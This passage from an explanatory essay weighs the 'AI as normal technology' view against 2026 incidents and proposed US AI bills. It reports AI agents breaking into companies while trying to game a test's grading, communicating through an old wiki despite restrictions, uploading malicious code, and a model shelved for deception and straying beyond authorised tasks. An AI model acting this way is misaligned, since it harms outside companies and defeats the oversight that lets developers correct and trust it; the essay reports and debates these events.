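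Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how the test would grade them. Some other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had broken into four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the reports to cockroaches, because people who see one usually have many.

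Many AI safety researchers think alignment is in crisis and expect it to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes the alarm that followed in September. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt other people, a ranking close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

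In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra for the magazine Noema, Archer (2026) denies that the incidents involved rogue AI. The essay argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when events made its instructions absurd and would stop to question them, but that language models can't do this. It describes them as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began. On this view, an agent that breaks into a company to get a better test score has reached the limit of its intelligence rather than formed a rebellious plan.

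This may be a good description, but it is less comforting than the title suggests. Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems still pose risks, and Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents had wills of their own or failed to question a task. The description also weakens the example of the paperclip robot. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system which took instructions too literally would fail early tests and go no further. OpenAI's agents did fail a test, but they were capable enough to harm outsiders in the process.

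Other writers think talk of rogue machines lets the companies off too lightly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who study the models' behaviour but neglect how managers designed the tests may build OpenAI's legal defence. The inquiries already involve a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, adds that awe at AI's power helps its makers raise money. Sinha thinks utopian hype and fear of rogue minds are equally misleading.

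The incidents fit the view that ordinary law can deal with AI accidents, because a known company ran a dangerous test and damaged somebody else's property. They count against the expectation that market forces will do the most to keep AI safe. OpenAI had plenty of expertise and strong commercial reasons to contain its agents, but failed to do so. Much of the damage fell on another company, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that firms neglect safety when others bear the cost, and that regulation has to make the firms bear it.

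In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Safety chief Saachi Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Someone who regards deception as an engineering problem can say that the tests worked, since OpenAI held the model back and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Alexander's side can answer that a newer model had become worse in the ways they fear, and that a model better at deception might have passed. Both points are fair. Shelving a model also does not prevent harm during testing, when the Hugging Face attack took place.

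### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

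These are close to what Thompson asked for, but they do not have all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's marks of an extraordinary measure. Blocking a model before release is precautionary, but a law that Congress debates and passes does not bypass normal government. Whether the burden falls on people who are not responsible depends on the danger. A developer may be only indirectly to blame when a criminal misuses its model, but it is the obvious party to regulate when its own agents break into another company. Narayanan and Kapoor devised the marks for a debate about misuse, and the marks give much weaker grounds for objecting to rules about agents that escape.

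The ordinary lawmaking that Paul Ohm favoured in Jotwell can produce strict rules. Drug regulators, for example, require companies to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and most people regard this as ordinary. Approval of AI models could become ordinary too, though a model that people can use for almost anything would be harder to test than a medicine.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the dangerous test, and liability would make the developer pay for the damage. Approval before release would have come too late. The proposed limits on the growth of capabilities are much more drastic, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to ask where the limits would stop.

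### Ordinary economics and exceptional risks

Nuclear technology shows that a technology can be economically ordinary and still pose exceptional risks. Nuclear power stations supply electricity that other sources can also provide, but nuclear weapons could destroy whole countries. Narayanan and Kapoor use this contrast to argue that AI accidents resemble nuclear power accidents, whose harms are mostly local. The comparison doesn't fit well for an agent that can reach any computer on the internet, because the harm it causes could spread widely.

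The economic effects of a technology depend on what most users do, but a catastrophe may need only one. Suppose n groups have access to a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. If they act independently, then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a thousand groups each have a 0.01 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. With ten thousand groups it is 63 percent, even if the extra nine thousand add almost nothing to the economy. Defences that made each group ten times less likely to succeed would bring it back to about 10 percent. Non-proliferation is meant to limit the number of groups, and resilience is meant to lower each group's chance of success. Kapoor and colleagues still expected in November that very capable models would stay widely available, so they want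 resilience to become central.

The formula leaves out misaligned AI, whose failures may not be independent. If every copy of a model has the same flaw, thousands of agents could fail together, as hundreds did in OpenAI's test. Nobody could foresee this by counting users or waiting for productivity statistics, because the danger can arise inside a laboratory before any customer has the model.

Critics who reject the word "normal" still disagree about policy. *ai is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal, since defenders can't safely slow down while their adversaries speed up. Futrelle instead wants aggressive regulation because of AI's dangers. They disagree about whether restrictions would hold back attackers more than defenders, and the forty years that factories took to electrify are not evidence for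 either side.
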